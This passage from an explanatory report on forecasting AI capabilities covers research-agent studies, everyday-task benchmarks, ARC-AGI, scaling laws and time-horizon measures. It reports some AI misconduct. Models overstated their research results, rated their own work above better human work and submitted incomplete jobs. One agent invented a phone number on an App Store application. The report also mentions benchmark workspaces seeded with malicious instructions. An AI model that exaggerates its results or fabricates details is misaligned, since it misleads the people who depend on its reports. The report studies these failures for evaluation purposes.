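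score = 100 × (result with the model's method − starting result) / (result with the human method − starting result)

With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, and Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their summary of the study "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Two newer models, which had learned about the human method in training, did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must lie in making the method work.

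The comparison is severe because the human method is one published success among many things researchers tried, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. Comparing against a different human method could also have given quite different scores.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps by themselves) two research questions. Human teams had studied both questions but had not yet published their answers, so the agents could not have memorised them. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. The same kinds of failure appeared when the team repeated the experiment with a different model and different software. The study comes from CRUX, an evaluation project based at Princeton, whose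 members recorded their predictions before the runs (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). This makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. Two papers are still very few, and the judges may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves.

The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it let several models run research projects without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the literature. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, all skills that training might improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, so results from the summer's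 models may already be out of date.

### Errands with many parts

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation launched with several partners on November 24, 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks. Its 100 tasks include reconciling expenses, booking venues and answering long email threads, and they draw on more than 10 million anonymised requests people had made to agents. Each task comes with a workspace of emails, receipts and spreadsheets, including outdated records and sometimes malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 53,100 runs of 12 models under five kinds of control software. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%.

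These percentages measure something different from Epoch's 65%, because Epoch gave credit for each requirement a model met, while ShellBench counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. Ninety of the tasks have 721 criteria in total, or about eight each. An agent with an independent 94.3% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would complete only 62.5% of the tasks (0.943^8 = 0.625). An agent can therefore have a low completion rate even when most of its work is right.

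Omissions were the most common fault, accounting for 51% of failures. In a task about a dinner party, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts met every requirement, usually because the agent had failed to include the files that supported its budget and timing. In a much more serious omission, agents failed to allow properly for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of attempts. Of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness, about one in ten still failed a safety check.

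GPT-6 Astra also ran each task three times under the same conditions. It succeeded all three times on 48.8% of tasks and at least once on 75.1%, so it never succeeded on about a quarter and had mixed results on another quarter. If it had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only 24.4% and at least once on 94.7%. So the agent has stable strengths and weaknesses, with a middle group of tasks where it is unreliable, a pattern that neither shallowness nor carelessness alone would produce.

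Other studies found much lower scores, but on older models. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported in July that models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. In October 2025, the data company Scale AI reported that the best agent it tested completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short or folders left empty. The three studies used different tasks and grading, so their scores don't form a trend.

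### When a test understates ability

A benchmark score can also understate what an agent can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a CAPTCHA or a faulty button can make an agent fail a task it is otherwise able to do. Benchmarks also contain hundreds of tasks, which limits how much evaluators can spend on each. The paper proposes adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and experts read the record of what it did. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

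In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which included writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Building the app cost $25. Nearly all of the $1,000 total went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the application form, which a test would not have caught if it checked only whether the app appeared in the store.

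Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success shows that something is possible but not how often it will happen, that credit is hard to divide when people help the agent, and that another team may be unable to repeat the run. They want such evaluations mainly as an early warning of what agents may soon do routinely.

The way testers connect a model to a task can matter as much as the choice of model. MINT Research describes a test from the ARC family in which the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions from view. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

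### Why proofs succeed where projects fail

Part of the contrast comes from differences in which models were used and which results were reported. An unreleased model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, whereas Epoch and ShellBench tested models that anyone can use. The mathematicians and AI companies also announced their successes but rarely reported their failures, while Epoch reported an average over every task it set.

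Missing context explains some failures at work, because a model usually gets one request and some files, while a new employee has months to learn what colleagues want. But more background would not obviously have helped in two of the cases above. Epoch supplied many examples of its graphic style, and ShellBench's agents mostly found the right information before leaving out part of the job.

The evidence counts against a general lack of understanding. If understanding means applying concepts correctly in new cases, a model with none could not have devised a new code with the right properties or found a flaw in HAWK. Narrower gaps are more plausible. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own token limit for a weakness in the models it was testing, it failed to apply the basic idea that a fault in an experiment's set-up can look like a result. The potemkin studies give reason to expect that it might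 have recognised the same mistake in someone else's experiment.

Checkable goals explain more of these results. The proofs and the HAWK attack have a definite standard of success, and Epoch found models better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones. Similarly, the argument in the Unique Games manuscript is correct but the exposition is dreadful, and Lean could check only the argument. In Epoch's search for a new training method, the models also had a number to improve and could run experiments to measure their progress, yet they achieved at most 15% of the human gain. A clear score evidently isn't enough when each attempt takes substantial resources and most ideas fail.

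The models' failures at work were failures to judge their own output more than gaps in skill. Models stopped at their first attempt, rated their own output above better human work, overstated their results and handed in incomplete jobs. A proof checker removes the need for that judgement. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models no longer look like simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to catch, because only someone who knows what good work looks like will notice what is missing.

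## What became of past failures

Critics have published examples of what language models can't do for as long as the models have existed, and for many of those examples we now know whether later models still fail. A forecaster can learn from what each failure was supposed to prove, when models stopped failing, and whether the improvement came from larger models, written-out reasoning, better software around the model, or training aimed at that test.

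### Pronouns that need common sense

In the Turing test, a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a successor in which the program must say what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. A program that relies on a clue unrelated to the changed word, such as which noun is nearer the pronoun, will pick the same noun in both sentences and get exactly half of them right. Levesque thought a program would need common sense to do better.

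In a 2016 competition on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of pronoun questions, no program did much better than chance. One reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another passed 90% that November. Both used language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun questions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that success on the test had not required common sense after all. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence, so the conclusion was not simply a change of standards after programs succeeded. Porada supports their conclusion with evidence from later models, which did well on the schemas but relatively poorly on some pronouns in ordinary text that look easier.

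### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among 99 entries. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task. Four of them asked models to:

- give the first digit of π after being told that π now means 462
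- complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy"
- choose between "dog" and "pigeon" for "A beagle is not a type of ___"
- judge whether "John has no pet" follows from "if John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John has no dog" (an inference called modus tollens)

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In the beagle question, the distractor is to say what a beagle is. Suppose a model can do the real task with probability T and the distractor with probability D, independently. If it can do the real task, it answers correctly. If it can do only the distractor, it answers wrongly, and if it can do neither, it guesses between two options:

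accuracy = T + (1 − T)(1 − D)/2

A small model that can do neither scores 50%. A larger one with D = 0.9 and T = 0.1 scores 14.5%, and an even larger one with D = 1 and T = 0.9 scores 90%. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises, so a forecaster who saw only the first two models would wrongly predict a further fall.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found this pattern in Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance reversed direction on six of the 11 tasks, improved steadily with size on one, and still got worse on four. It could remain poor despite a reversal, as on negation, where even the best PaLM model was close to chance. But when the researchers added one worked example with its reasoning to the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones on negation, and models of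 every size were nearly perfect on modus tollens.

The original modus tollens result was also weaker evidence of bad logic than it seemed. The correct answer was always "yes", so a model biased toward "no" would score zero. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on this task, yet it scored below chance on the altered quotations, worse than every GPT-3 model.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on nine of the prize tasks. All three scored above 98% on modus tollens. Longer reasoning made little difference on negation.

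The same study found new tasks on which reasoning lowered accuracy. In a typical question, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model must count the fruits while ignoring irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as the researchers let it reason for longer. In one case it first answered correctly that a board game and a video game make two games. With more reasoning, it took the 13 from "13% probability", doubled it and answered 26. Written reasoning had therefore removed some old failures and introduced at least one new one, though these models are now more than a year old.

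### Four famous questions

In 2024, many people shared examples of ChatGPT saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. Models read tokens instead of letters, so they have to work out a word's spelling before they can count its letters. OpenAI's o1, released that September, could write the word out letter by letter and count correctly. A model that can run code can use a program to count the letters instead.

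Reasoning models also generally get Karpathy's question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger right. A likely cause of the error was that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions, dates and Bible verses. In October 2024, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that Llama 3.1 8B often answered correctly when they switched off neurons related to such subjects. The model evidently could compare decimals, but these associations interfered.

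Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of GPT-3's failures in August 2020 and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. The blogger Scott Alexander retried some of the prompts in June 2022, and a newer version of GPT-3 handled several of them sensibly. By then OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions. That probably helped, because the original GPT-3 only continued texts, and in fiction a drink with an odd ingredient often turns out to be poisoned.

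In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. In March 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this example. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, so it had probably not learned the answer from the interview. But GPT-4 could also process images, so its success does not show that text alone was enough, and one correct answer is weak evidence of physical knowledge in general.

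### Do developers patch famous examples?

Critics often suspect that developers train a model on its best-known mistakes without fixing the underlying weakness. In 2022 the economist Gary Smith made this accusation after GPT-3's answers to some of his questions suddenly improved. Deliberate patching is hard to prove from outside, and it would look the same as accidental contamination of the training data, since well-known failures are soon posted across the web with the right answers. But researchers can test whether the model also answers new versions of the question correctly.

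The Winograd schemas offer the clearest comparison. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, took 100 of the original sentences, many of which appear in common training collections, and 100 from the test set of WinoGrande, a later benchmark that keeps its answers private. They reworded all of them and tested ten models released up to 2024. Averaging their results gives:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
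|---|---|---|
| Famous Winograd sentences | 82% | 58% |
| WinoGrande sentences with private answers | 68% | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%. The famous sentences looked much easier in their original wording, but once reworded they were no easier than the others. Familiarity is the most likely reason for their extra drop, but it can't explain the ten points that both sets lost. Some of that loss may come from a change in scoring. The score for the original sentences used the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank, while the score for the reworded ones used the probability it assigned to the answer itself.

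In other cases, too, models have failed on variants of well-known problems. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users found that it sometimes insisted "blueberry" has three b's, long after counting the r's in "strawberry" had become a standard test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the published problem about Alice's brother but did badly on an unpublished variant.

Still, newer models have also improved on new questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the fresh questions in Humanity's First Exam. Developers may have trained on the failures that inspired the benchmark, but that training must then have helped with different questions, not only with the ones earlier models had failed. A famous question is a poor measure of progress once it has been published, but the progress can still be real.

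### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 so that memorised answers would be useless. The solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids, as in the related ConceptARC puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse at first. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o about 5%. In 2024 the top entry reached 53.5%, partly by training its model further during the test. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with low reasoning and 88% with high. Beger and colleagues cite a human average of 64% on a somewhat easier set.

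ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 because reasoning models were overtaking the first version. Its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and they take people about 300 seconds each, up from 30 for the first version's. Leading models first scored in the low single digits, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next competition with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%, in results announced on December 4, 2026. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles.

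Better reasoning was only part of the explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running on an open model, write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions. Frieder found that no single component accounted for the result.

The foundation also suspects that companies had trained models on similar puzzles. A developer can generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train a model on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not how much that raised its score. When Beger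 and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points but still solved most of the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games instead of fixed puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says this format was meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid but gets no instructions, so has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two of them could be at most half as long as two separate programs. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1% that March.

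By September 3, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. With the standard software, it needed the maximum reasoning setting to reach 62.7% and scored 38.6% at medium. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98% at every setting from medium up. Much of the remaining failure therefore came from having to reconstruct its earlier reasoning on each move.

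OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game. No leading model had got past the first level under the official software. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by building an agent system around it. This was on public games, which are weaker evidence because developers can practise on them. Under the competition's limits on computing, the best entry scored 72.56% in December.

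The foundation had argued in April that models reason well only in domains where they have extensive knowledge and exact feedback. Astra's result on unfamiliar games counts against a strict version of that claim, although Astra may have learned to explore by practicing on other games.

### Failures that have lasted

Visual perception has improved more slowly. ClockBench, published in September 2025, tested models on pictures of analog clocks. The best model read 13% correctly, while people read 89%. By April 2026, the best model read about half correctly, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In November 2026, most of the errors models made on Humanity's First Exam still came from misreading pictures, including miscounting objects, and more reasoning hardly helped.

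Larger models aren't always better at answering questions about pictures, either. *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026) compared models of different sizes within four families and lists 13 kinds of picture question on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three families. Combining several views of a scene produced 22 of these reversals, across all four families, while jigsaw puzzles and locating objects produced them in three. With so many comparisons, some reversals will occur by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the result on multiple views than for entries such as thermodynamics, which had only three reversals.

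### Which failures enter the record

Surveys of the literature on failures have mostly classified them. Kostikova and colleagues identified 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models from 2022 to early 2025, and found that reasoning was the most studied limitation. Song and colleagues sort failures into those that affect many tasks, those confined to one domain, and those that appear only when the wording changes. Neither group tracked each failure through later models to see how long it lasted.

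Famous failures are also a biased sample, because people share the striking ones. Developers hear about these and have a reason to fix them, so they may disappear faster than obscure failures. A dull failure, such as an agent leaving out a supporting file, may last for years without anyone naming it.

Chance can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions, independently on every attempt. A critic who asks each question once will collect about 200 failures. If the critic asks those 200 again, the model will get about 160 right without having improved.

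When a benchmark is built from tasks that current models fail, low first scores are partly a result of the design and do not show that models have reached a lasting limit. *ARC Prize 2025* describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, took scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that broad knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems are separate. By December, the winning score on that benchmark was 91.25%.

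The prize tasks are a somewhat better sample because the organisers fixed the list before anyone knew which failures would last. But they chose only tasks that models failed, so even this list can't show how quickly failures disappear in general.

| Failure | Published | Overcome | What removed it | Evidence from new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | 2019 | Larger models and training on similar questions | Models up to 2024 did much worse after rewording |
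| Modus tollens | 2022 | 2023, by GPT-4 | Scale; reasoning also worked | None; the correct answer was always "yes" |
| Negation | 2022 | No clear date | A worked example with reasoning helped PaLM | Longer reasoning made little difference in 2025 |
| Letters in "strawberry" | 2024 | September 2024, by o1 | Reasoning or code | GPT-5 could still miscount "blueberry" |
| 9.11 and 9.9 | 2024 | Soon after, by reasoning models | Mainly reasoning | No matched test |
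| Marcus and Davis's stories | 2020 | Several by 2022 | Probably scale and instruction training | No matched test |
| LeCun's table | 2022 | 2023, by GPT-4 | Probably scale | No matched test, but most training data predated the example |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | Reasoning | GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points when symbols replaced digits |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | December 2026, in the competition | Agents that test programs, and probably practice on similar puzzles | 91.25% on hidden puzzles |
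| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Stronger models that kept their reasoning | 99.9% on games not released to the public |
| Reading clocks | September 2025 | Not by April 2026 | Partial improvement, cause unclear | No matched test |
| Counting in pictures | Before 2024 | Not fully by November 2026 | Newer models make fewer errors | Errors remain on new pictures |

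## Forecasting ability from benchmark trends

Models have overcome many of their best-known failures, but that history doesn't show how quickly new abilities will arrive. Forecasters estimate this by extending trend lines. They usually argue that more computing power in training lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error raises its benchmark scores, and that higher scores mean it can do more useful work. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

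### From computing power to useful work

A model's prediction error, or loss, measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. For a single word it is −ln P(word), so a model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that was certain of it has a loss of 0. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss falls smoothly as the amount of training computation C grows:

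L(C) ≈ (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Increasing computation tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the starting amount. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Kearns attributes much of this decade's investment in AI to faith in these laws, and estimates that the computation used to train language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017.

The link from computation to loss is the best established of the three, but it covers less than it used to. The curve holds when developers increase parameters and data in the right proportions, and it describes the loss on text like the training text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models and how much a model writes before it answers. For example, o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it reasoned more, which no curve of training computation would predict.

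A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%. A better-trained model might give them 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now picks the wrong one. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which scores fell for a while as models got larger.

The two models that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores both fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on every work task Hong reported.

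### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the small models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's smaller versions did badly at adding three-digit numbers, but the largest got about 80% of such sums right. If important abilities appear this way, forecasters will fail to predict them by extending trends from smaller models.

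Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Most of the reported cases used rules that give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p^20:

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer correct |
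|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

When only fully correct answers count, a nine-point rise in accuracy per step can raise the score by 70 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement with model size looked gradual. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

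The reply is right that forecasters should track partial credit as well as finished answers. But the jumps still matter to someone who needs the whole answer, because the tool has gone from usually failing to usually working. Longer tasks have their own jumps, since a 200-step answer needs 0.999 accuracy per step to reach the same 82%. To predict when a model will manage such a task, a forecaster has to know how many steps it takes and whether the model can recover from a mistake, and for most real work nobody knows either.

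Scores that give partial credit can also miss progress altogether. For example, the small network that learned to add on a clock was forming a general method long before its answers to new sums improved.

### One number for many benchmarks

A benchmark is informative for only part of its life. While every model scores near zero it can't separate them, and once they all score near 100% it can't separate them again. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

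score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. With α = 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Because some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, finding the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

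Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Whether two 10-point gains are equally large also depends on the assumed curve, because a different curve could fit the same scores while stretching one part of the scale. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring how fast models are improving.

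A single number can summarize a model's capability only because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages, since, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores correlate strongly among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age.

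### General ability or many separate ones?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ beyond a common factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Only one other component accounted for more variation than would be expected from random data, and that result was borderline.

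This smaller component had positive weights for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights for understanding video and for the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

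Two explanations would produce the same dominant factor. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. The analysis covers models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that gap in mathematics did not last. Either a general improvement or separate work on mathematics could have closed it, so its disappearance doesn't show which explanation is right.

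A single dominant factor in benchmark scores is no evidence against shallow competence. Even if models succeed only on cases that resemble their training data, a developer who adds data on every subject will raise all the scores together. To distinguish a deep general ability from a collection of separate ones, we would need tasks that no developer has prepared for, since only the deep ability would carry over to them. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is private.

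Researchers disagree on how many factors explain benchmark scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who used different models and tests, found a single general one. The factors found in such analyses tend to reflect model size, so Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of the abilities rather than as one of them. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the usual scaling-law method did. His data came from a public leaderboard of open models, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

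### What an average hides

Two models can have the same index and very different profiles. To measure this, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first compare a model's score x on each task with the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ, cut off at 3 and −3

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z values across all tasks. A model with the same z value on every task has J = 0, whether it performs above or below people.

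In one worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human contestants on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below people on ARC-AGI-1, giving it an average of 0.49 and a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above humans on the same tests, which raised the average to 1.38 and lowered J to 0.91, so the newer model was both stronger and more even across the two tests. Two tests are only enough to illustrate the method.

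The cap of three standard deviations keeps one extreme score from dominating the index, but it also hides the kind of ability that has mattered most in 2026. A model that passes the cap in mathematics and goes on to prove famous theorems gets no further credit, so J will fall as the model's weaker areas catch up to the cap. The index also depends on how broad the task categories are. A single "vision" category hides how well a model counts mugs. It also hides whether the model fails at random or fails on the same picture every time, a difference that pass^k detects.

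### Predicting success question by question

Trusting a model only on easy questions may not solve this problem. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and rated each question by how hard people would find it. Larger models improved most on the hard questions, but the researchers found no error-free range of easy questions in any family. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones tended to give wrong answers instead.

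The newest model in that study was GPT-4, and models have become far more reliable since, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam show. But the same benchmark showed that a question's difficulty for humans is still a poor predictor of whether a model will get it wrong.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales. Each scale rates how much of one thing a question demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of a subject. GPT-4o rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in spatial reasoning should do well on a question that demands level 3 quantitative reasoning and badly on one that demands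 level 3 spatial reasoning, whatever its average. Using only the ratings, a statistical program correctly predicted about 88% of the time whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a given question correctly. It also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks than programs that used the wording of the questions.

This is the most promising way to forecast uneven abilities because it makes a testable prediction for each question. Morris and colleagues treat the resulting profiles as a map of a model's strengths and weaknesses. The method's weakness is that people wrote the scales, so the scales cover demands that people notice. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash would rate low on nearly every scale, so the method would have predicted success for most of the models that wrongly answered "walk". Skill ratings also could not have predicted the cases in Humanity's First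 Exam where models failed one question but solved three others that needed the same skill.

### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the clock. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length t. An AI agent then tries each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

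P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

T₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, from which the last column follows:

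| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

These models are from April 2026 or earlier. On November 20, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues with longer tasks. Citing this update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. If the ratio of Astra's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours.

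### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The simplest theory is that an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, as in Mineault and colleagues' formula. The horizon for any success rate q is then

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(1/q) / ln 2

The theory predicts that the 80% and 99% horizons are 0.32 and 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. All six measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are below 0.32, most by nearly half, so the theory fits poorly. Models fail more of the short tasks than it predicts, and fewer of the long ones.

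Mineault and colleagues interpreted the ratio as a sign of how well models recover from mistakes, but differences between tasks can also lower it. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but ten times higher on half of the tasks than on the other half. The ratio for the whole collection is then about 0.24, even though every task fits the theory.

METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six attempts would have given the same result every time on only 3% of them. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent can do some two-hour tasks dependably and others not at all,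 rather than having an even chance on each, and the tasks it can do can't be identified by length alone.

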